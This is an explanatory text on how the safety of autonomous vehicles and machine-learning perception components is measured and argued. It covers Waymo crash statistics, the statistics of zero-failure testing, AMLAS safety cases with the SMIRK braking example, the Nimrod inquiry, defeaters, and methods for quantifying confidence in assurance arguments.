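Some critics want a stricter comparison group. In July 2026, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with researchers at Hunter College, compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers and put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times theirs. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The analysis also rested on only three Waymo crashes,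 including the San Francisco crash in which the Waymo was stopped at a red light. A count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Still, professional drivers are a reasonable comparison group for a taxi service, and Open Plans continues to recommend that comparison.

Trends in crash rates also need careful reading because reporting rules can change. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of this drop may come from a June 2025 change in federal rules that raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash.

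Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less than the average driver on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about particular kinds of crash. In the preprint, Waymo's rate of crashes with pedestrians was 76% below the human rate, but that figure rests on a single crash, and the confidence interval runs from 97% below to 69% above. Waymo's larger dataset is far more convincing, as it has seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. The results also don't extend to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

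### What makes a trial count

The zero-failure formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system doesn't change. Engineers can easily violate any of these assumptions without noticing.

A video shows the same pedestrian in many consecutive frames, and a detector that finds the person in one frame will probably find them in the next. Suppose a test has 30 frames of each of ten people, and the detector finds each person in either all of their frames or none. The test then has ten independent trials, not 300. If the detector missed no one, the test would support a claim that the miss rate is at most 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

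The mix of test conditions also has to match the mix in service. Suppose a car's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight and 5% at dusk. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test appear at dusk, the overall miss rate is about 0.2%. For drivers who meet 20% of their pedestrians at dusk, the rate rises to about 1.1%. This change in conditions is called distribution shift. A larger test with the original mix would estimate the 0.2% rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show the rate those drivers face. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another.

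*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include some of the risk from untested conditions in the calculation. In its example, a component may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs on German roads. To show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images, it must miss fewer than 149. But the component may meet conditions the test did not cover, for instance if the car crosses into France or Germany redesigns its signs. If 0.05% of the images in service fall outside the tested conditions, and the component might fail on all of them, its permitted miss rate within the tested conditions drops to 0.15%, or about 105 misses in the test. If such images made up 0.2%, they would use up the whole allowance and no test result would be good enough. The difficulty is that the share of images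 outside the tested conditions is largely an expert's estimate.

Changing the system weakens the evidence from earlier trials. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures after the repair. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on images unrelated to the original problem. Waymo's figures pool many software versions, so they describe the service's record over several years, not the performance of the version now on the road. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for clear results, and relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

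Reusing test data makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose developers make 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and run each through the 299-encounter test. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64% if their results are independent. Developers who look at the missed images and retrain on similar ones make this worse, because the detector gradually adapts to the test. The assessor can address this by using fresh data for every attempt, or by revealing only whether a version passed and requiring a longer run without misses. A run of about 600 encounters would keep the chance that any such version passes below 5% for up to 20 attempts.

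No real test meets all these conditions perfectly. The formula is still useful because it shows how much evidence a claim would need even in the best case. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, recommends using it to expose claims based on far too little driving.

### Starting from what is already known

RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. The same post calls this assumption unrealistic, because nobody would develop such a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives.

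Bayesian inference combines earlier confidence with test results. The usual version requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. It then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. In that distribution, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above the limit p otherwise. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

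θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose design reviews and track tests justify 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. After about 76 million miles without a death, the probability that the car is no worse than human drivers would rise to 95%. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the car needs about 300 million such miles. This can exceed RAND's figure because the result is a probability that the car meets the limit, which is a stronger conclusion than RAND's.

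The reduction in testing therefore comes from the initial 90% confidence, and the assessor has to show where that figure came from. Even with the same initial confidence, demonstrating a requirement as extreme as one failure in a billion hours would still take about 95,000 years of testing.

### Dividing the inputs by expected use

An assessor can also learn more from each test image. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimate how likely an input in service is to fall there and what proportion of the inputs there the model gets wrong. Multiplying these two numbers for each cell and adding up the results estimates the probability that the model misclassifies a random input in service.

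With three very large cells, the calculation for a pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Conditions | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Dusk | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.27% |

Dusk is the rarest condition but contributes the most errors, so it deserves extra testing. If drivers later use the car more at dusk, the assessor can change the weights without repeating the tests.

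The real cells are far smaller, covering only slight variations of an input, so Dong and colleagues can use evidence about robustness. They estimate the share of wrong answers within each cell, which is more useful when some risk is acceptable than the yes or no given by a proof of local robustness. The method assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label and that the estimated pattern of use is accurate. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for a camera, because nobody knows how often each possible street scene occurs. New weights also can't account for a kind of scene that is missing from the cells.

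### Testing in simulation

A simulator can quickly produce millions of miles of driving, with as many pedestrians at dusk as the assessor wants. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but added that confidence then depends on whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers detects every failure. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator cannot reveal some dangerous kind of failure, a billion simulated miles without a failure do not change that probability.

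Simulation is particularly useful for events too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This gives some evidence about deaths without hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The evidence depends on the reconstructions being realistic, and it leaves out crashes that a driverless car would cause but a human driver would not.

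## How is a safety case for a machine-learning component built?

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers use it to combine results such as a robustness proof, a simulated crash and a count of missed pedestrians, since none of these alone shows that a car is safe enough to sell. The developer writes the case, and an assessor looks for faults in it.

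Standards and regulations require safety cases for nuclear energy, air-traffic control and medical devices, and engineers also use them in aerospace, rail and defence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that engineers turned to safety cases earlier, when software spread quickly through safety-related systems, and that machine learning is in a similar position because it has no established safety practice and designs vary widely. A safety case gives developers more freedom to choose their evidence than a standard that prescribes steps, but they have to explain why that evidence is enough.

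### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000". The evidence might be a test report, and the argument is the reasoning for why the report supports the claim. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim holds, including the operational design domain.

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle at the top. Arrows lead down to smaller goals that should together establish it, and a parallelogram between the main goal and the smaller ones states the strategy for splitting it. Each finished branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give the context. Ovals contain assumptions, which the engineers take as true, and justifications, which give reasons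 for a choice. A diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

For the braking car, a very small case might look like this:

- Goal: the detector is safe enough for automatic braking.
  - Context: urban roads in daylight, below 50 km/h.
  - Assumption: missed people and needless braking are the only hazards.
  - Strategy: argue about each hazard separately.
    - Goal: the detector misses at most one person in 10,000. Solution: the report of an independent test.
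    - Goal: it causes at most 100 needless stops per million kilometres. Solution: the record of a road trial.

The diagram makes the reasoning easy to follow, but it would look just as complete if the test had included no wheelchair users. At each split, the assessor has to check whether the smaller goals, if all true, would establish the larger one.

Engineers often reuse arguments as patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

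### The six stages of AMLAS

Safety researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method that provides a GSN pattern for each stage of building a machine-learning component. It is designed mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and the 2025 version does not cover large language models. AMLAS covers only the component, so the developer needs a separate safety case for the rest of the system.

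| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it. | Hazard analysis, and descriptions of the system and its environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The numerical requirements on the model capture those safety requirements. | Expert review and simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for developing and verifying the model. | Reasons for each data requirement, a log of how the data were produced, and checks of the result |
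| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model suitably. | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs it did not meet during development. | Independent tests and, where possible, proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component meets its requirements inside the real system and will continue to do so. | Integration tests, hardware checks and monitoring |

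Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs. In the scoping stage, they consider how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, how often signs occur and how much distance the car needs to stop. They settle on a requirement to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, with false detections in fewer than 1% of frames and position errors of no more than 1.2 metres.

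These figures make sense only in combination with the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so a later component has to ignore signs that appear in isolated frames. Scoping fails if engineers get such a dependency wrong or overlook a hazard. AMLAS includes no check for either error, because the component's safety case is built on the assumption that the system's engineers identified the right safety requirements.

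Problems can also arise when engineers translate these requirements into measures of a model's performance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what engineers manage to specify. They also note that performance measures do not measure risk. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 and misreading it as 70 both count as one error, but the second is far more dangerous.

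The stop-sign example has a problem of this kind. Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds, and it counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one well enough. A detector that found 92% of the signs with no false alarms, but never found the rest, would score about 0.92. It would pass but break the original requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the minimum score guarantees the original requirements, but 0.90 does not seem to. Separate limits for each requirement would be safer, and the 2021 guidance warned against relying too much on a single measure.

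AMLAS requires relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance in the data. Completeness is usually the hardest to achieve because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to cover. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur. One image of each would reveal almost nothing about error rates. By the zero-failure formula, showing a miss rate of at most 1% in every combination would take 299 independent images of each without a miss, or more than half a million in total.

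Wrong labels are another problem, because the measured error rate depends partly on how people labelled the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for eye scans whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

The evidence for the learning stage is often weaker. In the stop-sign example, the developers choose a YOLO detector because others have used it for driving, and they start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they do little to show that the new model is safe. The internal tests are better evidence, unless the developers have let the test images influence the training.

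An independent team then verifies the model on images that the developers have not seen. Paterson and colleagues advise testers to include an unusually large share of difficult but realistic cases. This helps to find faults, but it makes the failure rate in the test differ from the rate in service. To estimate the rate in service, the team must either use a second, representative test set or weight the results by expected use, as Dong and colleagues do.

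Developers can add proofs at this stage. Guarantees about tiny pixel changes are little evidence of how the detector performs in bad weather, so the 2025 version suggests using a mathematical model of fog instead. In its illustration, the detector meets its requirement until the fog reaches 0.5 on the model's scale. The safety case must then include evidence that the model resembles real fog and that fog on the car's roads stays below 0.5.

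At deployment, the rest of the system can compensate for some of the model's errors. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is 80% accurate in single frames, with a majority vote taken over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. But consecutive frames look alike, so the errors may not be independent. If the detector gets either all five frames right or all five wrong, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

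The 2025 version covers changes after development in more detail. Engineers list their assumptions about the hardware, software and environment, check them before deployment and monitor them in service. For example, the car's computer may store the network's weights less precisely, so engineers have to repeat the tests on it. Monitoring can also reveal new hazards. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, so they reconsidered the original hazard analysis.

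### SMIRK, from hazard to monitor

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, the simulated braking system introduced at the start. They believe they were the first people outside York to apply AMLAS in full. The domain is deliberately simple: rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 documents, datasets and other items.

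SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLO detector then checks the camera image for a person. Borg and colleagues identified the same two hazards as for the braking car. They judged that a driver could often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do nothing about needless braking. Their argument about needless braking runs as follows:

1. The hazard is that the car brakes hard for something that is not a person.
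2. The component must therefore reject objects that do not resemble its training data.
3. In numbers, it may produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres.
4. The data come from a simulator, with eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cubes and cones. No figure or shape appears in more than one dataset. The verification set contains a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.
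5. In the independent test, the detector alone produced 0.21% false positives, twice the limit.
6. With an out-of-distribution monitor, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, the rate fell to 0.015%.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learned to do this from the training images, so it should reconstruct familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and leaves the braking to the driver.

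The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected people:

| Measure | Limit in the requirements | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all three limits. Borg and colleagues report that the version with the monitor passes, but they compare the last result with a limit of 3%, while their written requirement is that 99% of sequences be good.

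The published counts also show which people the monitor rejected. It caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres: 2,546 of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. Each figure appears in roughly 30,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of his images. That is above the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only when the results for all three figures are combined. The monitor may have rejected the worker so often because the training set had only three human figures, none in work clothes. Borg and colleagues did check children separately, as the most troublesome group, but the miss rate for children was only 0.81%.

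The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. The car braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hardly slowed before impact. The car never braked for a simple shape. The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, braking in all 25 would support only the claim that the car fails to brake at most 11% of the time.

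Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's domain, but they acknowledge that it leaves much unshown. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one. The simulator contains only objects that someone has added, so the detector has been exposed to very few of the objects found on real roads. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature.

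The acceptance criteria have a weak basis too. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, a figure taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked this figure in a feasibility study and in system tests. But they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, so meeting it does not show that the risk is acceptable.

### Other ways to organise the evidence

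AMLAS follows the order in which developers build a component. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from how a failure occurs. For example, a shortage of certain training images leaves a weakness in the model. A particular input exposes the weakness, the model gives a wrong output, and the system fails if nothing corrects that output. The safety case should explain how each piece of evidence bears on this chain of events.

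Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

- Direct measurements of how often the whole machine-learning system fails.
- Tests for particular weaknesses in the model, such as missing people who are partly hidden.
- Evidence about measures that catch errors during operation, such as a comparison with radar.
- Evidence about design choices, such as better training data or a narrower domain.

The argument then has the following form, where k stands for each relevant kind of error or weakness:

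if E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k for every k, then probably 1 − λ ≥ AC

E_k is the model's result in a test for that weakness, and VT_k is the target result. OT_k is the share of such errors that runtime measures catch, and DC_k is the share they need to catch. λ is the failure rate of the whole system, and AC is the lowest acceptable success rate.

Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the radar catches 90% of those misses. The system then misses one person in 10,000, provided engineers measured the 90% on people the camera had missed. If they measured it on all pedestrians, the true miss rate could be much worse, because people the camera misses may also be hard for the radar to detect.

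SMIRK exposes a gap in this formula. OT_k accounts for the errors a monitor catches, but the formula has no term for correct detections that the monitor rejects. Measuring the complete system, the first kind of evidence on Burton's list, would reveal the problem if engineers counted results separately for each group of pedestrians.

Another design puts two claims at the top of the case. The first is that the failure rate is below a fixed limit, with a stated level of confidence. The limit might be based on the performance of human drivers or an existing system. The second is that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning they have added safety measures until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes.

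Each claim makes up for a weakness in the other. If the best available sign recogniser misreads one stop sign in 200, its developers may have done everything practicable, but the car could still be too dangerous to drive. Only a fixed limit would rule it out. But a fixed limit alone would let developers stop as soon as they met it, even if an easy improvement remained. SMIRK's overall miss rate of 3.2% is well below its 7% limit. However, adding pictures of construction workers to the training data would take little effort in a simulator, so the team would struggle to argue that the remaining risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

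### Is the evidence enough for the claim?

In all these designs, someone has to show that the evidence is enough, because the diagram or formula cannot. AMLAS requires developers to justify their test data and results, but it cannot provide the justification. Burton calls the inference from the evidence to the acceptance criterion a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible. With two top-level claims, someone still has to show that the test represents real use and decide which costs are reasonable.

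SMIRK's miss rate of 3.2% per image could come from either of two failure patterns with very different consequences. If the system missed each pedestrian only in occasional single frames, it would typically brake a tenth of a second late, in which time a car at 70 km/h travels about two metres. If it missed the same 3.2% of pedestrians in every frame, it would never brake for about one person in 31.

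The limit on five-image sequences helps distinguish these cases. If the misses with the monitor had been independent, only about 0.3% of sequences would have contained more than one. In fact 2.3% did, so misses tended to occur in the same sequences. SMIRK's design makes this worse, because once the monitor rejects an object, the system keeps rejecting it. To estimate the number of injuries from these figures, an assessor would also need to know how often people step in front of such cars and how often drivers brake in time.

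Paterson and colleagues list three open questions about AMLAS: how to define precise measures for the safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service. The first two are largely questions about sufficiency. Burton attributes the lack of agreement about sufficiency partly to a division of labour between safety engineers, who have described how to structure arguments without setting detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine-learning researchers, who have improved individual measures without showing that these lead to an acceptable level of safety. Burton thinks methods may eventually be shown to work for particular applications, but does not expect one set to suit all of them.

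Conventional safety cases also depend on judgement, but a written argument at least lets outsiders examine that judgement. How much they can find depends on what the developer publishes. Borg and colleagues released their data, their code and the results for each group, so a reader can trace most of the additional misses to the construction worker. If they had reported only the overall miss rate of 3.2%, the case would have had the same structure, but nobody outside the team could have found the problem.

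## How much confidence does a safety case justify?

Developers usually write the safety case for their own system, or pay a consultant to do it, and they want an assessor to accept it. A well-organised argument may therefore reflect its author's skill more than the system's safety, as happened with a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case written in the previous two years had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

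The danger could have been identified beforehand. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees, the bay had no fire suppression system, and the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks. But the safety case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. The crews and engineers who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

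According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved in the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so they treated open hazards as paperwork to finish. The fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was rated "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave lists seven factors that contributed to the accident, including the original design, the ageing of the fleet and budget cuts. He also found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, therefore overstates his findings when she claims that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable", although he thinks many military ones had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

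### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, attributes such failures to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and interpret what they find as support. She adds that they can always produce such evidence, even if the system is unsafe. According to Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, research shows that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

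A team arguing that the braking car is safe might collect a million kilometres of safe driving, a robustness proof and a test with 30,000 pedestrians. All of this evidence could be accurate even if nobody had thought about wheelchair users. A team assigned to find ways the car could kill someone would be more likely to think of them.

Leveson concludes that certifiers should not rely on arguments for safety at all. She prefers hazard analysis, especially her own method, STPA, which starts from a model of how people and machines control the system and looks for ways in which that control could fail. Haddon-Cave wants to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases". Their main claim would be that the risks are under control, and the people who operate and maintain the system would help write the cases.

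These positions overlap more than they seem to. A safety case depends on a good hazard analysis, and after an STPA someone still has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not they draw that argument as a diagram.

Paperwork can also take time away from engineering. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave found that consultants charged large sums for long documents about aircraft they might never have examined. Some of their GSN diagrams were yards long, and he warns that such complexity gives false comfort.

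### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Britain kept safety cases after Nimrod. It also created the Military Aviation Authority, which the defence ministry's Defence Equipment & Support counts among the review's most significant results. The authority's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on their common pitfalls.

Nobody has shown by experiment that safety cases reduce accidents, and even their supporters admit this. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), written at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, calls the evidence for their value poor. The main study of the effectiveness of safety cases relied on published literature and interviews.

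Better evidence would be hard to get because major accidents are rare. Suppose offshore platforms average one major accident per 1,000 platform-years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 45,000 platform-years with safety cases and as many without. They would also have to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other differences between the platforms.

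Leveson has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her. He helped develop Britain's offshore rules, so he is not neutral. But he cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that these rules improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Such improvements could plausibly prevent accidents, but the finding does not show how many.

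Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. In practice, a regulator has to decide whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money on alternatives such as more testing or stricter rules.

### Review and defeaters

Wilkinson proposes countering confirmation bias with a regulator who challenges the safety case rigorously. Independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. Years earlier, a former railway inspector had told an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

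Authors can also make the search for objections part of the case. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Suppose the claim is that the car's detector misses at most one person in 10,000. Possible defeaters include:

- The test images come from the same streets as the training images.
- The annotators overlooked some of the people whom the detector also missed, so the test did not count them.
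- An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes the detector's threshold. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, gives a similar example and notes that reviewers may miss it if they think only about accidents.

The people writing a safety case record each defeater, then answer it with evidence, change the system, narrow the claim or accept the remaining doubt. For SMIRK, the defeater "the monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothes" would have led directly to the case of the construction worker.

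One published case, about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage, lists 105 defeaters plus nine residual ones. But even a long list may omit an important one, because authors who overlook a hazard will probably overlook the corresponding defeater. Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing their own list before reading the authors'.

### Assurance 2.0

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, the method described in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022). The method also requires each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. In many safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely.

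The small GSN case in the previous section shows the difference. Its main claim, that the detector is safe enough, is based on the detector meeting one limit on missed people and another on needless stops. This step is not deductive unless the case also includes the claims that there are no other hazards and that meeting both limits makes the risk acceptable. These claims may be hard to support, but once they are written down, a reviewer can challenge them and the case has to include evidence for them.

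Deductive steps do not make the evidence certain. Inferring a miss rate on real roads from a test result requires a claim that the test resembles real use, and only observation can support that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that this is enough, but a third fault may still occur. Someone then has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

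For machine learning, the claim that the test resembles real use is often the weakest part of the case. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby prefer designs that place little trust in the learned component.

### Ten claims at 95% confidence

Suppose the car's case depends on ten claims, about such matters as the hazard list, the labels, the test data and the radar, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

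0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of ten independent claims, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. To be 95% confident in all ten, the reviewer would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

However, the claims are unlikely to be independent. The same team wrote them, and several may rely on the same images or simulator. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a mistake in the data that would make all ten claims false, and the remaining doubts are independent. Confidence in each claim is still 95%, but the probability that all ten are true rises to about 86%. If the reviewer assumes nothing about how the doubts are related, that probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

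Shared causes have the opposite effect when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. If two tests each have a 5% chance of misleading, and their errors are independent, both mislead 0.25% of the time. If they use the same faulty labels, both could mislead 5% of the time. Assuming independence can therefore make a case look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Bayesian networks and belief functions

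One more elaborate method, the Bayesian network, handles these relationships by giving each claim a probability that depends on the claims below it. Analysts specify whether a claim needs all of its supporting claims or only one, how much each matters, and how much doubt would remain if they were all true. Software then calculates the probability of the top claim.

Belief functions, from Dempster–Shafer theory, separate disbelief from ignorance. In one version, belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. If nobody has tested the detector in fog, uncertainty about the claim that it works there is 1. If it fails half of a long series of fog tests, belief and disbelief might each be close to 0.5. A single probability of 50% could describe both situations, although only the first clearly calls for more tests.

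Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They tried to construct cases in which each technique gave an implausible answer, staying close to the examples its inventors had published. They succeeded for nine techniques, but lacked a suitable example to start from for the other three.

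In one Bayesian network, lowering confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 89% to 86%. Someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

A technique based on belief functions had two problems. In an argument with 21 hazards, strong evidence that engineers had failed to eliminate one hazard lowered the overall safety score only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

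Another technique rated the hazard list by whether its authors and checkers were independent, whether there were records of them attending workshops, and whether information about their competence existed. The list could earn the highest rating even if that information showed they were incompetent.

Defenders can reply that a technique may work well in ordinary cases even if it fails in extreme ones, but Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for this. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same step again, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The experimenters also used these ratings to calibrate the technique they were testing, so its agreement with the students is weaker evidence that it works.

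### How much work do these methods take?

Graydon and Holloway also complained that nobody had shown these methods to be practical for full-sized arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated how much work three methods require: a Bayesian network, belief functions, and their own method, Certus. In Certus, analysts describe their confidence in words such as "high" and write rules for combining them.

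They modelled an argument as a regular tree with about 350 claims and items of evidence, a size based on six published cases. They then counted the decisions an analyst would make. In the worst case, the analyst sets everything by hand. In the average case, one step in five needs special settings and software supplies most of the others. They assumed 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument and five minutes for each decision about evidence.

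| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Belief functions | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they chose the times by intuition. Different times would change the gaps between the three methods but not their order in the average case. Belief functions take longest mainly because analysts make two decisions about each item of evidence, at five minutes each. If they made both in the same five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 15. Five minutes seems too short for evidence such as a road trial, where a reviewer may need days to check whether the test resembled real use.

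Even so, a trustworthy estimate of whether a car is safe would be well worth a few days' work. The study measures only effort, so it doesn't address the more serious objection that the estimates may be wrong. The methods may be more useful for finding weak points. If a small change in one judgement greatly changes the result, that judgement deserves a closer look, though the others aren't necessarily harmless.

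### What a reviewer can conclude

A good safety case lets a reviewer conclude that the claim follows from the stated evidence and assumptions, and that a serious search found no unanswered reason to reject it. This is a reasonable basis for a decision, but it does not give the probability that the system is safe. The case may include a measured failure rate with a confidence level, but that figure depends on the rest of the argument being right.

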